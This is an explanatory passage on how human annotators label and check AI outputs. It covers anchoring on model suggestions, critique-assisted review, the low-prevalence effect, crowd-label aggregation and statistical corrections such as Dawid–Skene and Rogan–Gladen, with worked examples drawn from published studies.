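When annotators could not see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the themes it suggested. With the suggestions on screen, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The control group applied "Basing decisions on data" to four of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motivation for vaccine decisions. The group that saw a plain list of suggestions applied it to 19, which would have given a health department a different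 picture of what mattered to people.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment had no gold labels, so the assisted labels may not have been worse. People often overlook labels when many could apply. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) compared labels from routine annotation, such as whether a speaker was male or vegetarian, with labels that annotators later revised. For eight of nine labels, more than 90% of the original uses were correct, but the original annotators often found only about half of the cases. A language model caught some of their omissions, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The comparison used items on which people and the model had disagreed, so it probably overstates how often annotators miss things. Still, some of the extra themes that the assisted groups labelled may have been present in the data.

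The altered labels also made the models look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted majority labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its list. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' answers had not changed. The scores rose because a suggestion counts as correct when annotators accept it, even if it is wrong.

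The last column of the earlier table shows the same effect. The weak machine is right 60% of the time but matches 78% of the labels it influenced. The good machine is right 90% of the time and matches 87%, so the 30-point gap in accuracy shrinks to nine points. A rival model would also lose marks on such a test wherever it gave the right answer but the annotators had accepted a wrong suggestion.

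### Who corrects a suggestion, and when

Beck and colleagues tested which wrong suggestions annotators notice by having 2,784 Prolific workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure attributed to an AI, and the workers judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written all the suggestions themselves and had gold labels from experts. They scored each worker on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

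Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures, as the abstract warns, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work seems mainly to have made people less willing to reject suggestions, right or wrong. With a machine that is usually right, this could improve overall accuracy while letting more of its few errors through.

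Some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical among them were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones. The benefit outweighed the harm when four out of seven suggestions were wrong, but the result is a weak reason to recruit sceptics to check a reliable model.

Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers nor the quality of three earlier suggestions had a clear effect. The kind of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits and similar slips, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the definitions printed on the screen. On another table the suggestion was correct, but confirming it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers got it right. Better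 models will probably make fewer easily spotted errors, so people may accept a larger share of the errors that remain. The experiment can't show whether workers would have done better without suggestions, because all of them saw suggestions.

Organisers sometimes track how many suggestions people accept, but this reveals little about which ones they accept. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students accepted about 70% of suggested labels, a rate that stayed stable throughout the work. It concludes that the students remained critical. The steady rate suggests that they weren't becoming more trusting, and students with suggestions were more accurate than those without. But an annotator can reject 30% of suggestions and still accept most of the wrong ones.

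### Evidence and critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried giving annotators reasons instead of labels. They trained a model to criticise short summaries and showed its criticisms to people who were looking for flaws. These people found about 50% more flaws than people without help. When someone had written the summary to mislead, people with help found the intended flaw 50% more often.

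Most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model. They used roughly as many of its criticisms as unassisted people found in total, so they must have added only about half as many flaws of their own. The model may already have listed what they would have found, or they may have searched less. The researchers also made the model criticize every summary, even a perfect one, and used separate scores to judge whether an answer needed criticism.

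Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review computer code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed them. The reviewers caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review.

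CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who started from its comments often deleted some and less often added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented ones, so people seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The researchers could make CriticGPT write longer reviews, which caught more bugs but also contained more invented and trivial ones. This length setting works much like an annotator's criterion for reporting a bug. All the test programs contained known bugs, however, so the study doesn't show how often CriticGPT would report bugs in a correct program.

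More recently, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people an AI's evidence with showing them its verdict. Prolific workers judged whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, where its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

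| What workers saw | Their accuracy when the checker's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the checker | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Quoted evidence helped people when the checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the checker was right but misled people when it was wrong. An annotator can use a quotation to reach a different conclusion from the checker's. Jain and colleagues also showed one group an argument for each verdict, and that group did about as well as people without help.

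In a later round, after many of the workers had gained practice, the average accuracy of unassisted workers on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer detectably improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. An organiser who tests a form of assistance on beginners may therefore need to retest it a few months later.

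### Ways to limit the influence

One remedy is to make annotators answer before they see the suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* used this order to avoid anchoring, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this order reduced overreliance. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tried it with an automatic judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points on the five-point scale.

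The raters disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the correct ones (d′ about 1.1, c about 0.7). They noticed 55% of four-point alterations but only 29% of two-point ones. They changed their own scores 21% of the time after an altered score and 17% of the time after a correct one. Only about one in six of the changes after an altered score moved towards it and away from the reference score.

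Few of the planted errors therefore reached the final scores, but the raters also made little use of good suggestions. On the items with unaltered suggestions, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points against reference scores based on the raters' original, unassisted answers. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so even this gain could come from practice. The study also had no group that saw the suggestions before scoring, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

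Answering first also adds work, because the annotator labels the item as usual and then reviews the suggestion. The organiser gets an independent label for every item, provided the software saves the original answer when the annotator revises it. That answer can contain mistakes that a model would detect. All 12 of Dong and colleagues' raters initially accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, a mistake the model judge detected.

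To save human time, an organiser can use people only where the model is unsure. Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of people for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set from the checker's 87.7% to 89.3% with unassisted people, and to 91.3% with people who saw evidence. Practice may explain much of the gap between 89.3% and 91.3%, because the assisted labels came from a later round. In the final round, the same method reached 90.3% with unassisted people.

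This method does not correct the model's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that the checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person reviewed. An organiser could estimate how common such mistakes are by having people review a random sample of the sentences with confident verdicts, without seeing those verdicts.

An unassisted sample is also useful when people review everything. The organiser picks items at random and has other annotators label them without suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues' control group served this purpose, and 200 excerpts were enough to show that one theme had become nearly five times as common. A sample of that size could easily miss a change from 10% to 12%. The organiser should score models against the unassisted labels and collect new samples as annotators gain experience. The sample is only useful if its annotators don't consult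 a chatbot on their own.

Comparing the two sets of labels shows how much the suggestions changed people's labels, but not how many wrong suggestions they accepted. To measure that, the organiser can plant wrong suggestions on items with known answers, as Beck and colleagues and Dong and colleagues did. The planted errors need to resemble the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues' workers caught about four in five wrong digits but fewer than one in three errors that required understanding the rules, so a test using only wrong digits would have made them seem better at catching errors than they were.

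## Why rare faults are missed

Many of the experiments described so far contained far more faults than an annotator would meet in ordinary work. Each worker in Beck and colleagues' experiment checked seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, and every program in McAleese and colleagues' test had a bug. A good chatbot may give only a few faulty answers in a hundred. When faults are that rare, people are less likely to flag any given item, faulty or not, so they miss a larger share of the faults and raise fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

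*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the best-known demonstration. People looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, a task much like checking luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

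### A higher threshold for flagging

The 141 people in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found 58% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. They correctly judged 98% of the empty displays to be empty at the higher prevalence and 99.6% at the lower. Calculated from these averages, d′, which measures how well people could tell the two kinds of display apart, was similar in both conditions, at about 2.3 and 2.4. The criterion, c, rose from about 0.9 to 1.5, which means people needed more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare.

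Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, and d′ did not reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the average may be exaggerated. The researchers left out more than half of the eligible comparisons because the original papers reported too little data. Still, reversing the direction of the effect would take many contrary unpublished results.

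Flagging less is also the right policy for an annotator who wants as many correct labels as possible. She should flag an answer only when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. In signal detection theory, an impression that lies a distance x above the midpoint between the two curves multiplies the odds of a fault by e^(d′x). The odds before she reads the answer are prevalence / (1 − prevalence), so the two possibilities are equally likely when x equals

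c* = ln[(1 − prevalence) / prevalence] / d′

c* is 0 when half of the answers are faulty. When 5% are faulty, as in the 1,000-answer example, it is about 1.63 for the annotator with a d′ of 1.81. With that criterion she would catch only 12 of the 50 faults and raise about five false alarms, but 96% of her labels would be correct, up from 89%. Paying her by the percentage of correct labels would therefore reward her for using a criterion that misses three-quarters of the faults.

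The criterion may not fully explain why rare faults are missed. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory with a second threshold, which determines how long people search before they give up. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, people judged images of skin lesions and learned after each one whether they were right. They answered 76 milliseconds sooner when cancers were rare. That hardly matters for a single image, but giving up early on a long chatbot answer could also lower d′, as a deadline can. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's attention drifts more often when there is little to find. If so, telling annotators to flag more readily would do little to reduce the misses caused by inattention.

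Some kinds of fault are also much rarer than faults in general. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Sensitivity measured across all faults together could therefore be high even if annotators miss most cases of one rare and dangerous kind.

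### Feedback can strengthen or reverse the effect

People can only adjust to the rarity of faults if they have some idea how rare the faults are, whether from experience, the organiser or feedback. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals judged whether images of white blood cells showed a blast, an abnormal cell that can be a sign of leukaemia. Nobody told them how many blasts to expect, and the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20% partway through.

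With feedback after every image, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion significantly. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to balance their two kinds of error. When blasts become rare, most of the mistakes feedback reveals are false alarms, so people report fewer blasts.

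The habit can persist after the feedback stops. The version with feedback ended with 20% blasts. Novices who did it first began the version without feedback at a criterion of 0.89, although half of the cells were now blasts. Those who did the version without feedback first began it at 0.04. Wolfe found a similar carry-over among 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. A round with feedback and few cancers made people more reluctant to report cancer in the next round, and a round with feedback and many cancers made them more willing. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next round as in the first.

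When a category has a vague boundary and people get no feedback, they can over-report it as it becomes rarer instead of missing it. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purple ones blue. Similarly, when unethical research proposals became rarer, people judged more of the borderline ones unethical. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist. This over-reporting has been weaker and less consistent in tasks with a clearer standard, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face.

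### When extra voters add misses

Taking the majority label from several people doesn't reliably prevent these misses, because rarity pushes everyone towards the same mistake. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined majority labels in two datasets from students who had classified 300 white blood cells. The students knew the share of blasts before each round and received no feedback during the main task.

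In the first set, from 39 students, 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were blasts, and a majority vote of seven produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than individuals did. In the second set, from 57 students, some worked mostly on rounds with 10% blasts. These students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and the majority vote missed more. Misses kept rising as the number of voters increased from one to three, five and seven. Where 90% of the cells were blasts, false alarms rose in the same way.

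Suppose each of three voters independently recognises a faulty item with probability p. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p gives the change from using three voters instead of one:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The first two factors are positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the last one determines the sign. Voting helps if p is above one half and hurts if it is below. More voters make either effect larger.

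| Chance that one voter catches a fault | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| 48.9% (the students at 10% blasts) | 48.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 29% |

The formula predicts only a small loss for the students because 48.9% is close to one half. An organiser would probably be more worried that paying seven people caught no more blasts than paying one.

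Majority voting may not help even when people catch more than half of the faults on average, because faults differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the faults are easy and each person has a 90% chance of catching each one, while the other half are hard and the chance is 30%. One person then catches 60% of all faults on average, but a majority of three catches 59% and a majority of seven 56%. With seven voters, the catch rate rises from 90% to over 99% for easy faults but falls from 30% to 13% for hard ones.

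Majority voting can raise overall accuracy while catching fewer faults. If the annotators in the 1,000-answer example had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, one annotator would catch 20 of the 50 faults and label 87.5% of the answers correctly. A majority vote of three would catch about 18 faults but label 94% of the answers correctly, because it would cut false alarms from 95 to about 27.

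### A field experiment with known-answer items

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment on DiagnosUs to see whether an organiser could prevent these misses. They randomly divided the app's users into four groups, and 290 people judged at least 200 images each. Two-thirds of the images stood for the unlabelled work. Users got no feedback on these, and 20% were blasts. The other third were known-answer items, with feedback after each answer. In two groups, 20% of the known-answer items were blasts. In the other two, 50% were, which raised the overall share of blasts in those groups to about 30%. Within each pair, one group answered yes or no, and the other used a slider to give the probability of a blast.

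The researchers built each crowd label from nine randomly chosen judgements. For yes/no answers they took the share of people who said "blast", and for probabilities they took the average. A label above 50% counted as a blast. The table gives error rates on the unlabelled images.

| Known-answer items and type of answer | Misses, one person | False alarms, one person | Misses, crowd of nine | False alarms, crowd of nine |
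|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% blasts, yes/no | 35–40% | 10–15% | 28% | under 3% |
| 20% blasts, probabilities | 35–40% | 10–15% | between 9% and 28% | under 3% |
| 20% blasts, each person's probabilities recalibrated | 58% | about 3% | about 55% | under 3% |
| 20% blasts, crowd average recalibrated as well | – | – | about 9% | about 3% |
| 50% blasts, all types of answer | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% | lower than with 20% | higher than with 20% |

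When the known-answer items were balanced, people made the two kinds of error at much more similar rates, even though the unlabelled images were the same. This is compatible with the finding that feedback strengthens the prevalence effect, because people learn from feedback how common faults are. An organiser can therefore make people readier to flag faults by putting more faults among the items with feedback.

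The experiment also changed the incentives. The yes/no groups competed for prizes based on their accuracy on the known-answer items. The best criterion for winning a prize was close to zero when half of those items were blasts, and well above zero when a fifth were. The researchers can't say how much of the change came from people's expectations and how much from the incentives, but an organiser who copies the design would get both effects.

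Asking for probabilities made no clear difference to individuals' errors, but it greatly reduced the crowd's misses when 20% of the known-answer items were blasts. A yes/no vote doesn't record how sure each person is. If three annotators put the chance of a fault at 45%, 40% and 95%, the item passes by two votes to one, but the average is 60%, so averaging would count it as faulty. *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar benefit with 400 Mechanical Turk workers. Individuals were right 66.3% of the time with either type of answer, while crowds were right 82.9% of the time with yes/no answers and 88.2% with probabilities.

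Getting people to report honest probabilities requires a suitable scoring rule. If the organiser counted only whether a probability was on the right side of 50%, people would have no reason to distinguish 55% from 95%. The probability groups in the field experiment were therefore scored on how close their answers came to the truth, using a rule under which people do best on average by stating what they believe.

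### Recalibrating the crowd average

People's probabilities can still be systematically too high or too low. Epping and colleagues corrected them with a formula called the linear-in-log-odds function, which turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability f:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

ln[p / (1 − p)] is the log-odds, which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. Increasing β raises all the probabilities. An α above 1 moves them further towards 0% or 100%, and an α below 1 moves them closer together. The researchers chose the α and β that best fitted the known-answer items and then applied them to the unlabelled images. They did this for each person separately, then again for the crowd averages.

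Correcting individuals alone raised their miss rate from 35–40% to 58%. Signal detection theory predicts almost the same figures for someone whose probabilities are right, although Epping and colleagues describe the result as a more extreme prevalence effect. The individuals' original error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. With 20% blasts, the criterion that maximises correct labels is ln(4) / 1.5, or 0.92, giving 57% misses and 5% false alarms. Misses are this common because someone with such weak evidence should rarely be more than 50% sure of a blast.

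Averaging these cautious probabilities does not fix the problem. Suppose nine people each start from a 20% chance that an image shows a blast, and each sees something that raises their estimate to 40%. If they noticed different things, the nine together have strong evidence of a blast, but their average is still 40%, so the image counts as normal. In one of the crowd datasets, about 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts.

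The second correction learns this from the known-answer items. With illustrative values of α = 3 and β = 2.8, an average of 36% becomes about 75%, and an average of 10% becomes about 2%. On the experiment's 150 blast images and 600 normal ones, recalibrated crowds missed about 14 blasts and raised about 18 false alarms, while crowds that voted yes or no missed 42 blasts. The recalibrated crowds also missed fewer blasts as the number of judgements per image grew.

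For yes/no labels, recalibrating the crowd average has the same effect as moving the cut-off. In the illustration, it raises every average above 28% to above 50%. The order of the images stays the same, so an organiser with enough known-answer items could get the same labels by picking a lower cut-off. The formula is more useful when she wants the probabilities themselves, for instance to send the most doubtful items to a specialist.

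Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the different labels, and the classifiers' errors followed the same pattern. In the conditions where 20% of the known-answer items were blasts, classifiers trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blasts. Classifiers trained on the yes/no crowd labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels themselves.

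The experiment doesn't show whether recalibrating each person was necessary, because the researchers recalibrated the crowd only after doing so. They also drew the known-answer and unlabelled images at random from the same collection, so the correction fit better than it would if an organiser's planted faults differed from the real ones. And 20% is not very rare. If only ten of 1,000 items were faulty, 9% misses and 3% false alarms would mean catching about nine faults and flagging about 30 sound items.

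### From blood cells to AI answers

Applying these results to AI answers requires some inference. Epping and colleagues say the effect may differ in strength and form in other fields, such as content moderation. Their annotators looked at one small image at a time, and three specialists had supplied the correct labels. A chatbot answer takes longer to read and can be wrong in many ways.

An annotator who checks facts and knows that the chatbot is usually right will probably become more reluctant to flag errors, as the students did when they knew that only 10% of the cells were blasts. Miss rates measured in experiments with many faults would then be lower than those in everyday checking. As models improve and faults become rarer, annotators could miss a larger share of them.

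Moderators who decide whether posts are offensive may instead start flagging milder posts as the worst ones disappear. The category has a vague boundary, and moderators often get no feedback. Levari and colleagues' participants widened their definitions under the same conditions, and Sigurdsson and colleagues suspected a similar reaction in video workers who had to keep answering "no". If the moderators' standard moved in this way, nobody could tell from the share of flagged posts.

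Known-answer items seem the most practical remedy for factual checks, but they have to include the kinds of faults that checkers need to find. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people searched for two rare letters, and adding known examples with feedback helped mainly with whichever letter the examples contained. By analogy, planting wrong dates may do little to help checkers notice that a safety warning is missing. The title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* also suggests that a second reader may be as good a use of the money as known-answer items.

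Planting extra faults gives a more precise estimate of annotators' sensitivity, but it can also raise that sensitivity. The estimate applies to the live work only while the planted faults remain in it and annotators can't recognise them. Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set for measurement, with the same share of faults as the live work.

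## Combining labels when the right answer exists but is unknown

Most items in a labelling job have no gold label, even when the question has a right answer. Organisers usually have several people judge each item, then combine their labels with a simple vote or a statistical model that estimates each person's error rates. With either method, the accuracy of the result depends on how often annotators make the same mistakes.

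### Majority voting and shared errors

Suppose three annotators judge the answers in the 1,000-answer example, each with the same 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity as before. If their errors are independent, a majority vote has 78.4% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity.

| Who decides | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 35 | 95 | 27% |
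| Majority of three, independent errors | 39 | 27 | 60% |
| Majority of five, independent errors | 42 | 8 | 84% |
| Majority of three, half-shared judgements | 37 | 61 | 38% |
| Majority of five, half-shared judgements | 38 | 52 | 43% |

The vote removes false alarms faster than misses because each annotator is right more often about sound answers than about faulty ones. (If each person catches less than half of the faults, voting makes misses worse, as it did for the students looking for rare blasts.)

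In the last two rows, all the annotators give the same label on a random half of the answers, as if one person had judged them, and judge the other half independently. Adding annotators helps only with the independent half, so even a thousand would raise about 48 false alarms.

Survey statisticians express this loss as an effective number of annotators. If n annotators' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

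effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the half-shared rows, ρ is 0.5, so three annotators are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and five are equivalent to 1.7. A panel of any size is equivalent to at most two.

### Estimating error rates without gold labels

A majority vote gives a careless annotator the same weight as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true labels. Dawid and Skene were working on patient records, where doctors who question the same patient may write down different answers.

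Their model describes each annotator with a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label to items of each true category. When the only labels are "faulty" and "sound", her sensitivity and specificity determine the whole matrix. The model assumes that annotators' errors are independent among items with the same true label.

The true labels would reveal the error rates, and the error rates would help to reveal the true labels. The method therefore starts from a rough guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

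1. Treat the current labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence of faults and each annotator's error rates.
2. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty.

In the second round, an item with a 60% probability of being faulty counts as 0.6 of a faulty item and 0.4 of a sound one. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The table shows 1,000 answers judged by annotators A, B and C. The last three columns give the probability that an answer is faulty.

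| Who flagged the answer | Answers | Majority vote | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 22 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| A and B, but not C | 12 | 100% | 51% | 22% |
| C and one of the others | 22 | 100% | 82% | 85% |
| C alone | 19 | 0% | 10% | 21% |
| A alone or B alone (85 each) | 170 | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Nobody | 755 | 0% | under 1% | under 1% |

The majority vote treats 56 answers as faulty and 944 as sound. A flagged 45 of the 56 (80.4%) and 85 of the 944 (9.0%), and B's figures are the same. C flagged 44 of the 56 (78.6%) but only 19 of the 944 (2.0%). For an answer that A and B flagged and C passed, the model compares two products:

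faulty: 0.056 × 0.804 × 0.804 × 0.214 ≈ 0.0077

sound: 0.944 × 0.090 × 0.090 × 0.980 ≈ 0.0075

Each product is the share of answers in that category multiplied by the chance of each annotator's label. The probability of a fault is 0.0077 / (0.0077 + 0.0075), or 51%. In the next round, these 12 answers count as about six faults instead of 12. That raises the estimate of C's sensitivity and lowers the estimates for A and B, so C's labels carry more weight.

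The estimates settle at a prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90% for A and B, and a sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 98% for C. The table shows the counts expected from 50 faulty answers if A and B had exactly those rates and C had 90% and 98%. The method recovers these values almost exactly from the labels alone because the example satisfies its assumptions.

Flagging every answer with a probability above 50% would catch about 41 faults with four false alarms. The majority vote would catch about 43 with 13 false alarms, so the model makes fewer errors overall but misses two more faults. An organiser who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm should flag everything above 20%. The lower threshold adds the answers that only C flagged and those that only C passed, and would catch about 47 faults with 28 false alarms.

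The model can also use labels from unreliable annotators. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that an annotator who flags 90% of items regardless of their true category has no influence on the result. A strict annotator who raises many false alarms can still be useful, because when she passes an item, that is evidence that it shouldn't be flagged. They applied the model to crowdworkers' judgements of which sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Most sentences got a label with high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. However, the model overestimates this certainty if the annotators share errors.

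### Two annotators and two batches

Three annotators can produce eight combinations of labels. The frequencies of these combinations provide seven independent numbers, since the eighth follows from the total. The model also has seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. Two annotators provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many sets of error rates fit the data equally well.

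Hui and Walter solved this problem in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) by using two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each of the two tests, and one prevalence for each population.

If A often flags answers that B passes, either A is raising false alarms or B is missing faults. In a second batch with more faults, these disagreements will be more common if they come mainly from B's misses, and less common if they come mainly from A's false alarms.

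Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using results from 555 people in an American school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that one test missed 3.4% of cases and the other 3.1%. An earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by a laboratory culture had found that the same tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

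The method assumes that the populations differ in prevalence, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests make their errors independently. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) calls these three assumptions, together with the use of two or more tests, the Hui–Walter paradigm. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests, which might well fail on the same people. The culture results are reassuring about misses but provide no check on false alarms.

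Swapping "faulty" and "sound" also always gives a second solution that fits the labels equally well. In the 1,000-answer example, 95% of the answers would be faulty, and the annotators would have a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 30%. The organiser has to rule this out by assuming that her annotators do better than chance.

For AI answers, the assumption of equal error rates across batches is the hardest to defend. If an organiser uses answers from an old chatbot as the batch with many faults and answers from a new one as the batch with few, the new chatbot's faults may be harder to spot, and annotators flag less readily when they expect few faults. Mixing the batches so that annotators can't tell them apart would remove the effect of expectations, but the new chatbot's faults could still be harder to spot.

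### Correcting the share of flagged answers

Sometimes an organiser only wants to know how many answers are faulty, and doesn't need to know which ones. The annotator in the 1,000-answer example flags 130 answers, or 13%, although only 5% are faulty. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed how to correct for this:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

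With her figures, this is (0.13 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.60, which gives the true 5%.

The flag rate is the sensitivity times the share of faulty answers, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of sound ones. Solving for the share of faulty answers gives the correction formula.

When faults are rare, the estimated prevalence depends heavily on the assumed specificity. If the organiser assumed 88% instead of 90%, she would estimate a prevalence of 1.7%, and if she assumed 92%, she would estimate 8.1%. With 85%, the formula gives −3.6%. This impossible result is at least a warning that the assumed error rates can't be right for these labels.

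Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example from HIV testing in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the specificity, which the researchers took from a separate study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

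The same thing happens with labels. If the organiser had estimated the error rates from 50 faulty and 50 sound known-answer items, the standard error of her 5% estimate would be about seven points, making the estimate almost useless. With 500 sound items instead of 50, it would be about three points. When faults are rare, sound known-answer items therefore matter more than faulty ones for estimating how common the faults are.

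Edwards and colleagues also stress that the error rates measured on the known-answer items must hold for the main data. If annotators flag the known-answer items more readily because these contain more faults, the correction will be wrong.

### When everyone believes the same wrong thing

Suppose 20 of the sound answers correctly tell users in Britain that they don't have to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing person. Many people believe they do. If every annotator flags these answers, their labels will be identical to those of the faulty answers that everyone caught, so both a vote and Dawid and Skene's model will treat them as faulty.

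The model may also underestimate the accuracy of an annotator who knows more than the rest of the panel. If a specialist joins, catches all 50 real faults and passes these 20 answers, the model will probably count 70 faults and record her as missing 20 of them. Her estimated sensitivity would be 71% instead of 100%. An annotator who caught only 35 of the real faults but also flagged the 20 sound answers would get a higher estimate, 79%.

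The model assumes that annotators make errors independently, so when an answer is sound, one annotator's wrong flag should not make another's more likely. The shared belief breaks this assumption because it leads annotators to wrongly flag the same answers. Adding more annotators who hold it raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2023) shows how choosing consistent annotators can leave this problem in place. Zhang, Mille and colleagues looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could evaluate summaries reliably. They gave 200 workers three summaries to judge on six criteria, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article, and compared the results with their own ratings. Only 26 made at most one mistake and passed an attention check. Twelve of them later completed a longer task.

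Eight of the 12 then finished a new task, in which they scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers. But on a random sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' scores correlated at only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the screened workers were accurate. Screening can therefore greatly raise agreement without assuring the organiser that the labels are accurate.

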